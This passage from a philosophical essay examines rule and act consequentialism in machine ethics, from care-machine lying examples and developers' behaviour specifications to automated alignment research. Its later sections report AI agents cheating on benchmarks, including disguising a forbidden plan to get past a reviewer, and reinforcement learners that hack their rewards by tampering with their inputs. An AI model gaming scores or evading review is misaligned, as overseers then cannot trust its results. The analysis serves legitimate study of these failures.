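where w(a) is the total weight of the act's consequences. If W(R) is negative, every instance of the rule is impermissible. Otherwise every instance is permissible, unless it also falls under another rule with a negative total.

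The test case is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease, each simulated on 100 patients. The programmers describe all three treatments as instances of the same rule, which is to give "uncertain cures".

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Net | Act-utilitarian clause | Rule-utilitarian clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | −5 | Impermissible | Permissible |
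| Beta | 30 | 25 | +5 | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | +20 | Permissible | Permissible |

The rule's total is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20, so the doctor may give any of the treatments, including alpha, which kills more people than it cures. A rule utilitarian would object that the program never compared this rule with a better one, such as "give the treatment with the best record". Berreby and colleagues describe rule utilitarianism as a theory on which one compares options and chooses the best, but their clause accepts any rule that does no net harm, even if another rule would do far more good.

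The verdict also depends on how the programmer groups the acts. If treatments that kill more than they cure had their own rule, its total would be −5 and alpha would be forbidden. The program also ignores how often doctors give each treatment, because it counts each one once. If doctors gave alpha ten times as often as the other two, the rule's real total would be −50 + 5 + 20 = −25, and all three treatments would be forbidden on that basis. The program also has no variables for how many doctors accept the rule or how hard it is to teach, which Hooker, Ridge and Smith argue about.

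The published code also seems to contain a mistake. It records a rule and a weight, but not which act the weight came from, so two acts with the same weight leave only one record. Three acts under the same rule with weights of −5, −5 and +8 should total −2 and be forbidden, but the code would count −5 only once, reach +3 and permit them.

The clause gives the right answer for the care machine's lies. If the programmer enters the helpful lies as one instance, worth +400, and the harmful lies as another, worth −720, the total is −320 and the program forbids both. The clause works here because the obvious alternative, never lying, happens to be worth 0, which is the clause's threshold.

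Replacing the module that defines the good changes the results again. In a second version, the doctor cares about the right to life, and the program counts every patient who isn't killed as a good effect, even those who stay ill. Alpha is then worth 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, beta 50 and gamma 40. The act-utilitarian clause now permits only alpha instead of only gamma, while the rule-utilitarian clause still permits all three. So the programmer still chooses the rules, their instances and the weights, and the program traces the consequences and adds them up, although Berreby and colleagues wanted to move moral reasoning from the programmer to the program.

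### Testing a machine's rules from outside

The machine doesn't have to apply the criterion itself. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose that designers write a machine's behaviour as "action plans" of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and test each plan against ethical principles. (This is John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University, not the Hooker who defends ideal codes.) Applying a principle to a plan yields a *test proposition*, which must be true for the plan to be ethical. Surveys or machine learning then supply the facts needed to check it. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson call the approach deontological, meaning that it starts from duties, although one of those duties is to maximise utility.

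The generalisation principle requires that an agent could rationally believe its reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Suppose an ambulance plans to use its siren whenever this would shorten a trip. If every ambulance did this, even without an emergency, other drivers might start ignoring sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. The plan fails the principle if a survey of drivers confirms that this would happen.

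The utility principle requires a plan to produce at least as much expected utility as any available alternative that passes the other tests. Expected utility can depend on local customs. Pulling out of a side street without waiting for a gap is dangerous where other drivers don't expect it, but may be acceptable where they make allowances for it.

The autonomy principle forbids plans that the agent must believe are incompatible with another person's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. In Kim and colleagues' example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, since they all require not being killed or badly hurt. Braking could cause a crash but might not, so it is compatible with the plans of the driver behind. The car should therefore brake, and it does not need to check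 utility because no other plan is left.

This last step can give badly wrong answers. If braking had a 90% chance of killing the driver behind, and not braking were certain to break the pedestrian's leg, the test would still favour braking, because the death is only possible while the broken leg is certain. An expected-value calculation would favour not braking under any ordinary weighting of the two harms.

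The generalisation test resembles rule utilitarianism, but it checks whether a plan would undermine its own reasons if everyone adopted it, not how good the results would be. The utility test does consider results, but only those of one agent's act. In Harsanyi's example of a thousand voters, the plan "if I expect the others to stay at home, I will stay at home" passes both tests. It generalises because everyone could follow it and the reason would still hold, and it maximises utility because one vote would achieve nothing. Each voter can therefore pass both tests while a very desirable measure fails, an outcome that Harsanyi's rule utilitarians avoid.

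Another difficulty, particular to machines, is that the test depends on people describing the plans honestly. Kim and colleagues require a plan to state the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the act, so a thief can't escape the test by planning to steal only watches. A person has such reasons even if nobody writes them down, but a machine's reasons are whatever conditions its engineers typed. If they limited the siren plan to ambulances whose number plates end in 7, drivers would probably still heed sirens, and the plan would pass.

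Kim and colleagues leave the engineering to others, though they think software could easily generate most of the test propositions and would have more trouble with utility. In their scheme, the designers apply the criterion and the machine only carries out the plans that passed, so it needs little computation.

### Bauer's two-level machine

The philosopher William Bauer argues for a machine that combines established moral rules with a utility calculator, much like the agents in Hare's two-level view. He argues mainly against Don Howard and Ioan Muntean's proposal for a machine based on virtue ethics. According to Bauer, a rule-based utilitarian machine can have the most important features of the virtuous one, as well as further benefits.

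Much depends on when a machine switches from following rules to act-utilitarian calculation. Hooker argued against using act-utilitarian reasoning to settle conflicts between rules, partly because people would lose confidence in the rules. Bauer replies that this concern doesn't apply to machine ethics, because confidence plays no role there.

Suppose the care machine has two rules, "do not lie" and "relieve distress", which conflict in the 170 conversations where it judges that a lie would help. If the calculator settles those conflicts, the machine lies in all 170 and loses 320, as it did when it had no rules. In the other 830 conversations it would have told the truth anyway. The rules change nothing, because the calculator still decides the cases where the machine's judgment is unreliable.

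Lying has a positive expected value only if the chance that it helps is above 8/13, or about 62%. This machine is right in 80 of 170 cases, or 47%. A designer could improve Bauer's proposal by letting the calculator decide only the kinds of conflict in which it was right more than 62% of the time in tests. But then someone outside the machine has to apply the criterion of right action to decide when the machine may use that criterion.

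The reply about confidence also seems mistaken for any machine that talks to people. Patients who know that the machine lies whenever it calculates that lying would do more good have less reason to believe its good news. If this reduced the value of each of the 830 truthful answers by 0.5, the loss would be 415, which is more than the net loss from the lies.

### Fixed rules and judgment in two companies' documents

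Developers describe in ordinary language how a language model should behave and train it to match the description, rather than writing out its action plans one by one. OpenAI's description is the *Model Spec* (2025). Its overview, written mainly for human readers, sets out the company's goals and the trade-offs between them, and the rest consists of direct instructions to the model. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company doesn't want models to pursue it autonomously. Models should follow a "chain of command" instead. Whatever moral theory OpenAI's staff may hold, this separates the standard by which people judge a procedure from the procedure itself.

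The version of October 29, 2026 keeps that structure but leaves more to judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that as models take more consequential actions, they need to act well in situations that their instructions don't address. The company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that harm minimisation requires the model both to respect firm safety boundaries and to take account of the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

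Each principle in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level of authority that determines who can override it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the hierarchy much the same. Only the Spec can contain root-level instructions, which have the highest authority. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that even hints from the context can override. OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level.

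The model must use judgment to work out what people want. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use a preference for predictable hours that the person mentioned earlier, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. But OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency, even if its prediction is good.

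Mowshowitz describes a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check first, but if the user confirms that they want to override the earlier instruction, it should order the cake. Mowshowitz thinks people ought to be able to bind themselves more firmly. A rule utilitarian would compare the two policies over all users, and the answer would depend on how often people regret overriding their earlier instruction and how often they regret being held to it.

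The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives judgment a larger role. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does impose. It reasons that rules are more predictable and harder to argue a model out of, but can't anticipate every situation. It reserves a short list of "hard constraints" for the worst cases, such as helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is not supposed to weigh these constraints against other considerations, even when it can't answer an argument for crossing one. Anthropic accepts that treating them as absolute may be a mistake in a few cases, but thinks the reliability is worth it. An act utilitarian who installs the care machine with the rule against lying also accepts some mistakes in exchange for reliability.

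In the constitution, honesty is not a hard constraint, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one, and Claude shouldn't tell even white lies. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all of them. For risky requests, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best policy for responding to them all. If 999 out of 1,000 senders would each gain 1 unit of benefit from an answer, and the other would use it to do 5,000 units of harm, the policy of answering has a net value of −4,001, even though almost every individual answer would do good.

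Those passages resemble the way a rule consequentialist chooses rules, but they don't make the constitution a rule-consequentialist document, because someone who cares about honesty for its own sake could accept all of them. Mowshowitz, for example, reads the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue, and calls the Model Spec's values "deontological principles and rules of action".

### What models learned from a consequentialist constitution

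A written principle guides a model only if training turns it into a disposition. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment on what models learn from constitutions based on different moral theories.

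They wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. One was consequentialist, one deontological, one based on Aristotle's account of virtue, and one, called Subordinate, required the model to serve ends that humans set. Article VII of the consequentialist constitution describes consequentialism as mainly a criterion of rightness, and allows agents to use rules of thumb, social norms or intuitions when these reliably lead to better outcomes. Article VIII adds that, according to rule consequentialism, acts are wrong when they break the rules whose public acceptance would have the best results. But under Article II, an act is right to the extent that it promotes the good compared with the alternatives. So when one of these rules requires a worse act, the constitution doesn't settle whether that act is wrong.

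The researchers began with Mistral 7B, a small language model, which they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse anything. A much larger model criticised the small model's answers to harmful requests against one constitution and rewrote them over several rounds. The small model then trained on 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The harmful requests covered many subjects in the "broad" versions, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the "narrow" versions.

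All the trained models became much safer. The researchers then presented 360 statements about ethics and asked the models whether they would say such things. The results for two of the constitutions were:

| Model | Harmful answers | Agreement with utilitarian statements | Agreement with deontological statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constitutional training | 92.1% | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 7.8% | 82% | 13% |
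| Consequentialist, harassment only | 18.5% | 84% | 32% |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 13.3% | 75% | 56% |
| Deontological, broad | 6.3% | 16% | 63% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 22.8% | 35% | 96% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 10.2% | 60% | 94% |

No constitution was safest in every comparison. The broad Virtuous model gave the fewest harmful answers overall, at 4.4%, but the Consequentialist model gave the fewest among those trained only on harassment. Safety also carried over to subjects the researchers had removed from the training data. After training only on illegal acts, the Consequentialist model gave harmful answers to 24.4% of requests for misinformation, down from 90.7% before training. The Deontological model did better, at 15.2%.

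Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that the models acquired distinct ethical outlooks, not just a general tendency to be good. The opposite changes in the last two columns support this. None of the lessons asked the models to endorse a moral theory, and all four constitutions led to much the same refusals. For instance, when asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the larger model's final versions all declined to help but gave different reasons. The consequentialist answer stressed damage to trust and teamwork, while the deontological answer stressed the co-worker's dignity and rights.

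The results are much weaker evidence about decision procedures. A model that has learned to mention consequences when it refuses may not be predicting any, and it may refuse harassment requests as automatically as a model that mentions duties. No one in the experiment estimated what would happen if a population of models accepted each constitution. The larger model applied the articles to one answer at a time, and the small model learned from the edited answers.

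The questionnaire can't separate a criterion from a procedure either. One statement expresses a belief in always following a precise set of rules, even when this sometimes does more harm than breaking them, and disagreement is scored as the utilitarian answer. Yet a follower of Hooker could agree with much of it, since the best rules for people to accept will sometimes do harm in a particular case. The broad Consequentialist model's agreement with deontological statements fell from 63% to 13%, which may mean that it learned Article II and very little of Articles VII and VIII. But most rule consequentialists would also reject many of these statements, because they insist on duty "regardless of the consequences". A better test would put the model in the position of the employee who left work early, see whether it lies to the boss, and ask separately whether lying would have been right. A model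 that told the truth but judged that a lie would have been right would be keeping the criterion and the procedure apart, whereas lying and then calling the lie wrong would show that the model's stated principle didn't guide its action.

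## Whether a machine can improve its rules from experience

Some of the rules that developers train into a model will be wrong. Mill thought people could go on improving moral rules indefinitely, but he distinguished this from skipping the rules and testing each act directly by utility. Similarly, sailors rely on a published almanac at sea, and astronomers can correct it in later editions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, Mill thought that people themselves could improve, as well as their society's rules. A code that suits one generation may therefore not suit the next, which is another reason to revise it.

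Mill assumed that the standard for judging rules would stay the same. A machine could also change that standard, or learn more about the world without changing its rules.

### What a machine could learn

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, put act and rule consequentialism into the notation of machine learning, which makes it easier to tell these possibilities apart. (This is the computer scientist Noah Smith, not Holly Smith.) Their formula for act consequentialism amounts to

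a* = argmax over a ∈ A of Σ_c p(c | a) × v(c)

Here A is the set of available acts, p(c | a) is the probability that act *a* has consequences *c*, and v(c) is the value of those consequences. The formula selects the act with the highest expected value.

For rule consequentialism, Card and Smith treat a set of rules as a policy π, which gives the probability of each act in each situation:

π* = argmax over π ∈ Π of E[Σₜ γᵗ × v(sₜ₊₁)]

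Π is the set of possible policies, and sₜ₊₁ is the state of the world after the act at step *t*. E is the expected value if the policy chooses every act. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later states count. At 0 only the immediate result matters, and at 1 all times matter equally.

A machine learns facts about consequences when it improves its estimates of the probabilities. The care machine might discover that most patients hear the truth from a relative within a week. A machine learns better rules when it finds a policy with a higher expected total while v and γ stay fixed, which is the improvement Mill had in mind. If v or γ changes, the machine has a new criterion, which might give patients' trust next year more weight relative to their fear tonight.

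Records of what happened to patients can correct a probability and help in comparing policies, but they cannot settle how to weigh fear against trust. Roff (2020) similarly argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that when a machine works out its own objective, it does not follow that the machine ought to pursue it. Card and Smith regard the choice of v as inherently contested and political.

Their second formula does not include acceptance rates, although they mention Hooker's version of the theory in a footnote. It also needs a limit on Π, because the best of all possible policies, like the best code of unlimited detail, prescribes the best act in each situation. Under that policy, the care machine would lie in exactly the 100 of its 1,000 conversations where a lie helps, for a total of +500. The machine cannot run this policy because it cannot tell which 100 they are. Among the policies it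 can run, never lying is the best, with a total of 0. So the formula describes a distinct kind of consequentialism only if Π contains just the policies that a particular machine can run, as in bounded optimality, or those that a population can learn.

### Why the machine should wait for a review

A designer could turn Mill's idea into a routine. The machine follows its current rule and records each situation, its action and the outcome. People, or another program, score those outcomes by the criterion and estimate how well other rules would have done in the same situations. At scheduled reviews, perhaps every three months, they keep or replace the rule, and the machine follows the chosen rule until the next review.

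Suppose that for a trial period the designers let the care machine lie whenever it judges that a lie would help. Such a lie helps 47% of the time and loses 1.9 on average, but nobody knows this yet. After one lie, there is a 47% chance that lying will look beneficial from the results so far. That chance falls to about 13% after ten lies and about 0.2% after 100. A machine that revised its rule after every conversation would therefore often adopt a harmful rule because of a few lucky results. Waiting for more results also does harm, since 100 such lies lose 188 on average. The designers could limit the damage by reviewing the rule early if something goes badly wrong.

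More data would not solve the other problem with constant revision. If the machine can rewrite its rule before each answer, using everything it believes about the current patient, the rule never stops it from doing anything. Whenever a lie seems best, it will add an exception for that patient and lie. It is then judging case by case again, which lost 320 in the original example. A rule protects the machine from its own errors only if the machine has to follow the rule even when it believes that breaking it would be better.

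A review also draws on information that the machine lacks during a conversation. The machine judges each time that the lie would help, but comparing 170 of these judgments with their results shows that 90 were wrong. Patients also benefit if the rule stays fixed between reviews, because they cannot rely on a rule that may have changed since yesterday.

### Learning from ethicists' verdicts

Nobody can score outcomes without already having a criterion. The Andersons built one into Jeremy, their act-utilitarian calculator. For their later eldercare system, EthEl, they tried to have a program learn a principle from ethicists' judgments.

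In each training case, a patient has refused a recommended treatment, and a health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored each option from −2 to +2 on how far it satisfied or violated each of the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. They counted 18 possible cases of this type and trained the program on four in which ethicists agreed on the better option. They also gave it the same four with the options reversed, as examples of a wrong preference.

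The program used inductive logic programming, a method that looks for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It began with the hypothesis that every option is preferable to every other, which fits both the right preferences and the wrong ones. It then added conditions until the hypothesis covered all the right preferences and none of the wrong ones. The resulting principle was that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. The principle gave the answers that ethicists accept in the other 14 cases.

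EthEl applies the principle to medication. A doctor enters when the patient should take a drug, how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the drug could do, and how many hours would pass before the harm occurred or the benefit disappeared. The scores change over time, and EthEl uses them to decide when to remind the patient and, if the patient keeps refusing, when to notify the doctor or another overseer.

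*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* gives the scores for an imaginary patient, Edith, who can safely wait a few hours for her pill. An hour after it is due, a reminder would do her no good and slightly intrude on her autonomy, so it scores (0, 0, −1) for harm, good and autonomy. Staying silent scores (0, 0, 2). The totals are −1 and 2, so EthEl stays silent. Some hours later the danger is much greater, so a reminder scores (2, 2, −1), for a total of 3, and EthEl reminds her.

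The Andersons' program subtracts one option's score on each duty from the other's and checks the differences against the conditions it has learned, rather than adding up the scores. In a sum, enough benefit can outweigh any loss of autonomy. But the learned principle, as worded, never permits a challenge to a fully autonomous refusal, no matter how much harm would follow.

With only three duties and two options, a short principle had a good chance of fitting all 18 cases. EthEl has no way to detect mistakes in the ethicists' verdicts. If the ethicists had all believed that doctors should hide a cancer diagnosis, a program of this kind would have learned to hide it, and only new verdicts could have changed its principle, however distressed patients later became.

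*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* objects that EthEl's judgments depend on expert intuitions. It proposes a future machine called HedonMed, which would start with EthEl's values, but experts would revise them as they learned which acts produce more happiness. HedonMed would thus keep its criterion and improve its rules. But it would also avoid any decision so unpopular that people would switch it off. Its record of outcomes would then include only decisions that users would tolerate, and might never include a treatment that helped patients but shocked their doctors.

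The statistician I. J. Good had made a more ambitious proposal in 1982, in an essay called *Ethical Machines*. Good imagined giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people call ethical, together with discussions of ethics, so that it could form one or more consistent general theories. The discussions matter because they include people's reasons and second thoughts as well as their verdicts. But if people approve of a comforting lie in one case and condemn a very similar one in another, a machine can restore consistency by changing either verdict, so it needs some other standard to choose between them.

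### Whether reinforcement learners are act utilitarians

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in the long run. Card and Smith note that this closely resembles their formula for rule consequentialism. Roff instead argues that a reinforcement learner is in effect a *hedonistic act utilitarian*, meaning an act utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain.

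According to Roff, the learner and the utilitarian both choose acts for the sake of some later good, and both must maximise. Both also rely on a signal that is not itself moral, which is pleasure or pain for the utilitarian and reward for the learner. Roff adds that maximising reward is both the learner's goal and its method, so its criterion of right action and its decision procedure coincide. Roff thinks that trying to separate the two leads at least to inconsistency, and that using them together is the most coherent approach.

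A learner that maximises reward is not necessarily a utilitarian, because designers can reward anything. If they subtracted 100 for every lie, whatever its effects, the learner would still maximise reward, but it would behave like a strict believer in duties. A learner that collects points in a game is not promoting anybody's well-being either. Roff is still right that choosing a reward is a moral decision, and that terms such as "value function" can hide this.

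The difference between training and use complicates the claim about method. During training, the rewards determine which policy the program ends up with. Afterwards, designers can switch off the learning and keep only the policy, which maps each situation to an act without estimating any reward. Card and Smith give a half-joking example of a neural network that does this, and point out that it would take the same time to choose in every situation. A learned policy resembles a rule in that the machine can follow it without consulting the standard by which its designers selected it.

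Not every reinforcement learner works this way. Some store an estimate of each act's long-run reward and choose the act with the highest estimate. This is closer to calculation, although the estimates come from earlier experience. Programs that search many moves ahead before every move fit Roff's description best. So whether a reinforcement learner calculates depends on its design.

A learned policy also lacks some of what makes a rule useful. Patients can learn the rule "this machine does not lie" and plan accordingly, but they cannot learn the millions of numbers in a neural network. The network might treat two almost identical patients differently, and nobody could predict this by reading those numbers. Also, nobody selected the policy by asking what would happen if everybody accepted it.

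Roff's other argument concerns *reward hacking*, in which a learner earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. Roff sees this as an old problem for utilitarianism. Jeremy Bentham held that the simple game of pushpin is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would feed people pleasant experiences, to argue that pleasure cannot be all that matters. Roff compares this machine with the learners studied by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, which can tamper with their own inputs and so receive high reward while ignoring the real world.

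The experience machine is a better comparison for an egoist than for a utilitarian, who would have to count all the people who went without help while the utilitarian was plugged in. Reward hacking is evidence against Roff's claim that the criterion and the decision procedure coincide. As Roff observes, a hack is acceptable by the standard of the reward and looks bad only by some outside standard, such as what the designers wanted. The designers can call it a hack only because their criterion differs from the quantity the machine maximises.

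### What the record leaves out

Card and Smith describe a bank that uses a program to decide who gets a loan. The bank can see which borrowers repay, but it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it refuses everyone without a credit history, even a million past loans will not show whether that rule is a mistake. A care machine that never lies has the same problem, since its records contain no lies whose results could be compared with those of telling the truth.

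One remedy is to depart from the rule at random. The bank could lend to 200 of the applicants it would normally refuse. If 170 of them repaid, it would have learned something valuable, but the other 30 might be worse off than if it had refused them. Card and Smith accept such experiments in medicine, where people largely agree about the aims, results usually carry over from one patient to another, and established safeguards protect the participants. They are much more sceptical of experimenting on complex social problems. Reinforcement learning generally needs a stable environment, a limited range of acts, a clear reward and huge amounts of data, and they expect most areas of policy to offer none of these.

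The effects of lying are hard to study by experiment, even in a hospital. Participants in a medical trial normally give informed consent, but a patient who has agreed that the machine may lie will hear its reassurances differently. The designers could instead study records of what human doctors told their patients. But doctors choose whom to deceive, and if they chose the most frightened patients, those patients might have done worse than the others whatever they were told.

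Rule consequentialism requires evidence that is even harder to get, because one machine's record cannot show what would happen if its practice became general. A single care machine's lies may all appear to have good results as long as other machines and doctors maintain patients' trust. A better experiment would give every machine in a hospital the same rule, tell the patients, and compare hospitals with different rules. But 20 hospitals with 1,000 conversations each would give the designers only 20 independent observations of how a rule affects trust, not 20,000. The experiment also would not show what happens when the rule spreads to the rest of society.

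The scores can also be misleading. The designers cannot observe well-being directly, so they might ask patients to rate each conversation out of ten. A comforting lie would get a high rating that evening, even if the patient discovered it a month later. A review based on these ratings would favour lying more strongly as the machine got better at hiding its lies. Collecting ratings later would help, except with patients who never discovered the lie or who died first.

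### Disasters that have not happened yet

A long test can fail to reveal rare disasters. Suppose a machine has followed a new rule 1,000 times without a disaster. If the disaster rate is *p*, the probability of 1,000 clean trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so at 95% confidence the trials rule out only rates above about 0.3%. If a disaster does 10,000 units of harm, a rate of 0.3% means an expected harm of 0.003 × 10,000 = 30 units per use.

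A rule that gained 5 in each of those 1,000 trials could therefore have an expected value of 5 − 30 = −25. The designers would need about 6,000 trials without a disaster to rule out a disaster rate high enough to cancel the gain.

| Trials without a disaster | Highest rate still allowed at 95% confidence | Expected loss per use at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
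| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, so a best guess would be lower. Someone who considered every possible disaster rate equally likely before the trials would estimate a rate of 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 trials without a disaster. The expected loss would then be about 10 per use, which is still twice the gain. Someone with good reason to think disasters almost impossible could accept the rule much sooner, but that reason would have to come from outside the trials.

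The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the future will resemble them. A thousand conversations in one quiet ward provide little evidence about how a rule will perform in an epidemic. If a rule could have very bad results, a developer cannot rely on experience alone and also has to understand how the harm could occur.

### AI agents that revise other models' training

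The clearest recent example of learning under a fixed standard is work at Anthropic on AI agents that do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief at the expense of the truth).

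Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. A separate monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, a separate program scored it, and the agent shared the result with the others. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

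People had chosen the three to five benchmarks that defined success for each behaviour. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the training closed. A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 had closed 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0 instead of the 60% an ordinary average would give. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

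The agents reduced all ten behaviours. Another version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), reports that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). In every case the top method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For the seven behaviours on which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

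In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a much stronger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on a broad behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. So a machine need not be more capable than the one it revises.

This is strong evidence that AI agents can find better ways to instil a disposition once people have decided how to measure it. The agents did not revise the measure, and nobody asked them what would happen if a whole population of models had the resulting dispositions. The measure also had to be broad, because when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise to others.

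Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these became a reported method, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three research runs at Arcadia Impact, also found that models told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with the wrong impression. A set review is a weaker safeguard if the reviewers cannot follow the record.

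Rare failures limit this method, as they limit the care machine's trials. A behaviour that is new or almost never occurs has no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on examples from earlier generations of systems to predict which failures will appear in the next.

If a rule is too dangerous to try, a machine has to compare it with other rules before anyone sees its results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, and the test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the preference was strong. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.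 Almost all the models were statistically close to chance.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it chose correctly in only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Those 18 pairs are the closer analogy to comparing two rules for the same situation. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, in these pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. But their standard has the same weakness as EthEl's, because it measures agreement with experts rather than whether the research succeeded.

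*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers later published in four areas of computer science. The agents were better at finding the directions a field was pursuing than at turning them into the concrete approaches its researchers chose. Models can learn some judgment from results. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) collected points in long tasks where an agent could go in either of two directions, and used the recorded outcomes to label the better one. A model trained on these choices gave advice that raised another agent's success rate on new tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. This approach needs recorded outcomes to learn from, so it is least helpful for rules nobody has tried.

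If machines also take over the reviews, they may make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. One reason, according to the post *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, is that research agents share weights, training methods and data, so their errors are correlated. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a serious fault in a rule. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they are copies with the same blind spot.

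## Whether more capable machines should calculate instead of following rules

The care machine that judged case by case made so many mistakes that it did worse than the one that never lied. A more capable machine would make fewer mistakes, so at some level of ability it might do better without the rule against lying. R. M. Hare similarly thought that how much people should calculate depends on how able they are to do it well.

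### The archangel and the prole

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, calls the two levels of moral thinking intuitive and critical. At the intuitive level, people act on simple principles they have learned, such as "keep your promises". The principles have to be simple because people cannot learn a principle beyond a certain complexity, and because a principle that fits only one situation is no help in the next. Someone without such habits would be like a driver who had to work out at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

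At the critical level, people choose these principles and settle conflicts between them. They look for a judgment they could accept whichever of the affected people they were. Hare argues that this leads to the same judgments as act utilitarianism. Principles at this level can be as specific as the case requires.

Hare wanted the learned principles to engage people's feelings. In one of his examples, a traveller hides a young woman in his luggage to get her out of East Berlin. He is sure that he ought to lie to the guards, but he feels guilty when he does. Hare thinks he would be a worse man if he felt nothing. People under stress easily "cook" their reasoning in their own favour, for example by deciding that a lie that gets them out of trouble will hardly hurt anyone, and a firmly rooted principle helps to prevent this. Hare disliked the phrase "rules of thumb" because a navigator has no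 qualms about departing from one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains the point with two measures. The *observance utility* of a principle is the good that comes from people doing what it requires, and its *acceptance utility* is roughly the good that comes from people intending to do what it requires. A principle that allows adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway might have higher observance utility than a flat prohibition. But it may have lower acceptance utility if would-be seducers are good at convincing themselves that a marriage is over.

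Hare then imagines two extreme characters. The *archangel* has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. He can immediately see all the consequences of every option in a new situation, so he needs no learned principles. The *prole*, a name from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, cannot think critically at all and has to get his principles from other people. Hare says that everybody resembles both to some degree, and that there is no philosophical answer to when a person should think like one or the other. It depends on the person's abilities at the time, and people who overrate themselves risk becoming "fallen archangels".

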